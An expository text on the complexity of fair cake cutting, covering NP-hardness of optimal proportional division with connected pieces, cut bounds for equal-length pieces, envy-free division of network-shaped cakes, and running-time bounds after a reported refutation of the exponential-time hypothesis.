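*Optimal Proportional Cake Cutting with Connected Pieces*, by Bei, Chen and colleagues, shows that finding the proportional division with connected pieces that has the highest total value is NP-hard, even if each agent values only one interval, and values it uniformly. The proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number has an agent who needs a piece of that length for her fair share. Two more agents each want one short interval,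 and these intervals leave two free stretches of equal length. If the numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 6, each stretch has length 9 and the agents fit exactly, as 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. If no equal split exists, someone has to take cake from a final agent who values it more highly, which lowers the total.

Fixing the order of the agents makes envy-free division hard, but it makes the best proportional division easy to find. Bei and colleagues do this in polynomial time by working from left to right, so the difficulty lies in choosing the order. If each density is a single straight line, the best order from left to right is by slope, relative to each agent's value for the whole cake. An efficient algorithm then gets within any fixed percentage of the best total, if it is allowed to fall short of exact proportionality by the same percentage. If the densities are step functions and the whole cake may be worth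 more to some agents than to others, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/√n of the best total.

### Pieces of equal length

Some conditions never rule out a solution and only make the pieces more fragmented. For example, proportional pieces may also have to be equal in length. If the valuations are given explicitly as step functions, we can meet this condition by cutting every segment on which they are all constant into n equal slices and giving each agent one slice of each. If each agent must also get a connected piece, the equal lengths fix all the cuts, and we can use matching to check whether a solution exists.

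Kawase and colleagues proved a bound of 2n − 2 cuts, which lies between these extremes. Fewer cuts are not always enough. Suppose that all agents want only the first 1/n of the cake and value it uniformly. Each agent must then get exactly 1/n² of the cake from this part and the rest of her length from the other part. Since all n agents share both parts, each part needs n − 1 cuts inside it. The total is 2n − 2 cuts, or six for four agents, which is twice as many as a connected division uses.

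The proof that 2n − 2 cuts are enough relies on a theorem about splitting necklaces, which applies directly if n is a power of a prime. Otherwise, n = rs for some prime power r. The proof divides the cake into r bundles of equal length with 2r − 2 cuts and assigns s agents to each, so that every agent values her group's bundle at 1/r or more. Dividing each bundle in the same way brings the total to

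$$(2r-2)+r(2s-2)=2rs-2 .$$

For envy-free divisions with equal lengths, 2n − 2 cuts are also enough if n is a prime power. For other n, the best upper bound is of order $n^{1.525}$, because the method separates off agents until a prime power remains. With 100 agents, it separates off three, leaving 97, and uses at most 1,080 cuts. The previous upper bound, n(n − 1), was 9,900, and the lower bound is 198.

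### A cake shaped like a network

A road or railway network shared by several companies can be treated as a graph-shaped cake. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026), in *The complexity of envy-free graph cutting*, study this version, in which each agent values every edge uniformly along its length and must get a connected part of the network. An envy-free division may not exist even for two agents. Suppose that three roads meet at a junction and both agents value each road at a third. If a road is cut partway along, one agent gets only its outer end, which is worth less than a third. Otherwise, one agent gets one road and the other gets two. In both cases, the agent with the smaller share envies the other.

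With more roads at the junction, the question becomes NP-hard for just two agents if both may use the junction. When the roads' values are the numbers in a partition problem, each less than half of the total, two agents with these values can share the network without envy only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums. On an interval, two agents can always avoid envy by cut and choose.

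If only one agent may own each junction, Deligkas and colleagues solve the problem in polynomial time on any network without loops, for any fixed number of agents. If agents may share junctions, their method also requires a limit on how many roads meet at one point. On networks with loops, both versions are NP-hard for two agents, even when at most three roads meet at any junction.

The problem is also easy if the number of edges is fixed, even if the number of agents can grow. An interval is also a network, a chain of edges, so connected envy-free division is solvable in polynomial time if all the agents' step functions share the same few breakpoints, as they do on the example cake. In the cakes that Kawase and colleagues use to prove PPAD-completeness, the number of breakpoints grows with the number of agents. The algorithm takes $n^{O(k^2)}$ steps for k edges, so it is impractical even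 for the German high-speed rail network, which has 23 edges in the paper's model.

### Running-time bounds after October 2026

NP-hardness alone gives no explicit lower bound on running time, so researchers often assume the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c > 0. The number of agents in the reduction above is proportional to the size of the formula. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether an envy-free division with a fixed order exists therefore takes exponential time in the number of agents.

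OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. The new algorithm takes about

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, which is eventually less than $2^{cn}$ for every positive c. Running-time lower bounds for cake cutting that rest on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, because, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

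The NP-hardness results in this section still hold, because the new algorithm is far from polynomial. It also does not speed up every NP problem, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables. It does not improve on the best algorithms for Subset Sum, which take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for n numbers. Subset Sum is closely related to the partition problem, which is used to prove the hardness results for proportional welfare and networks.
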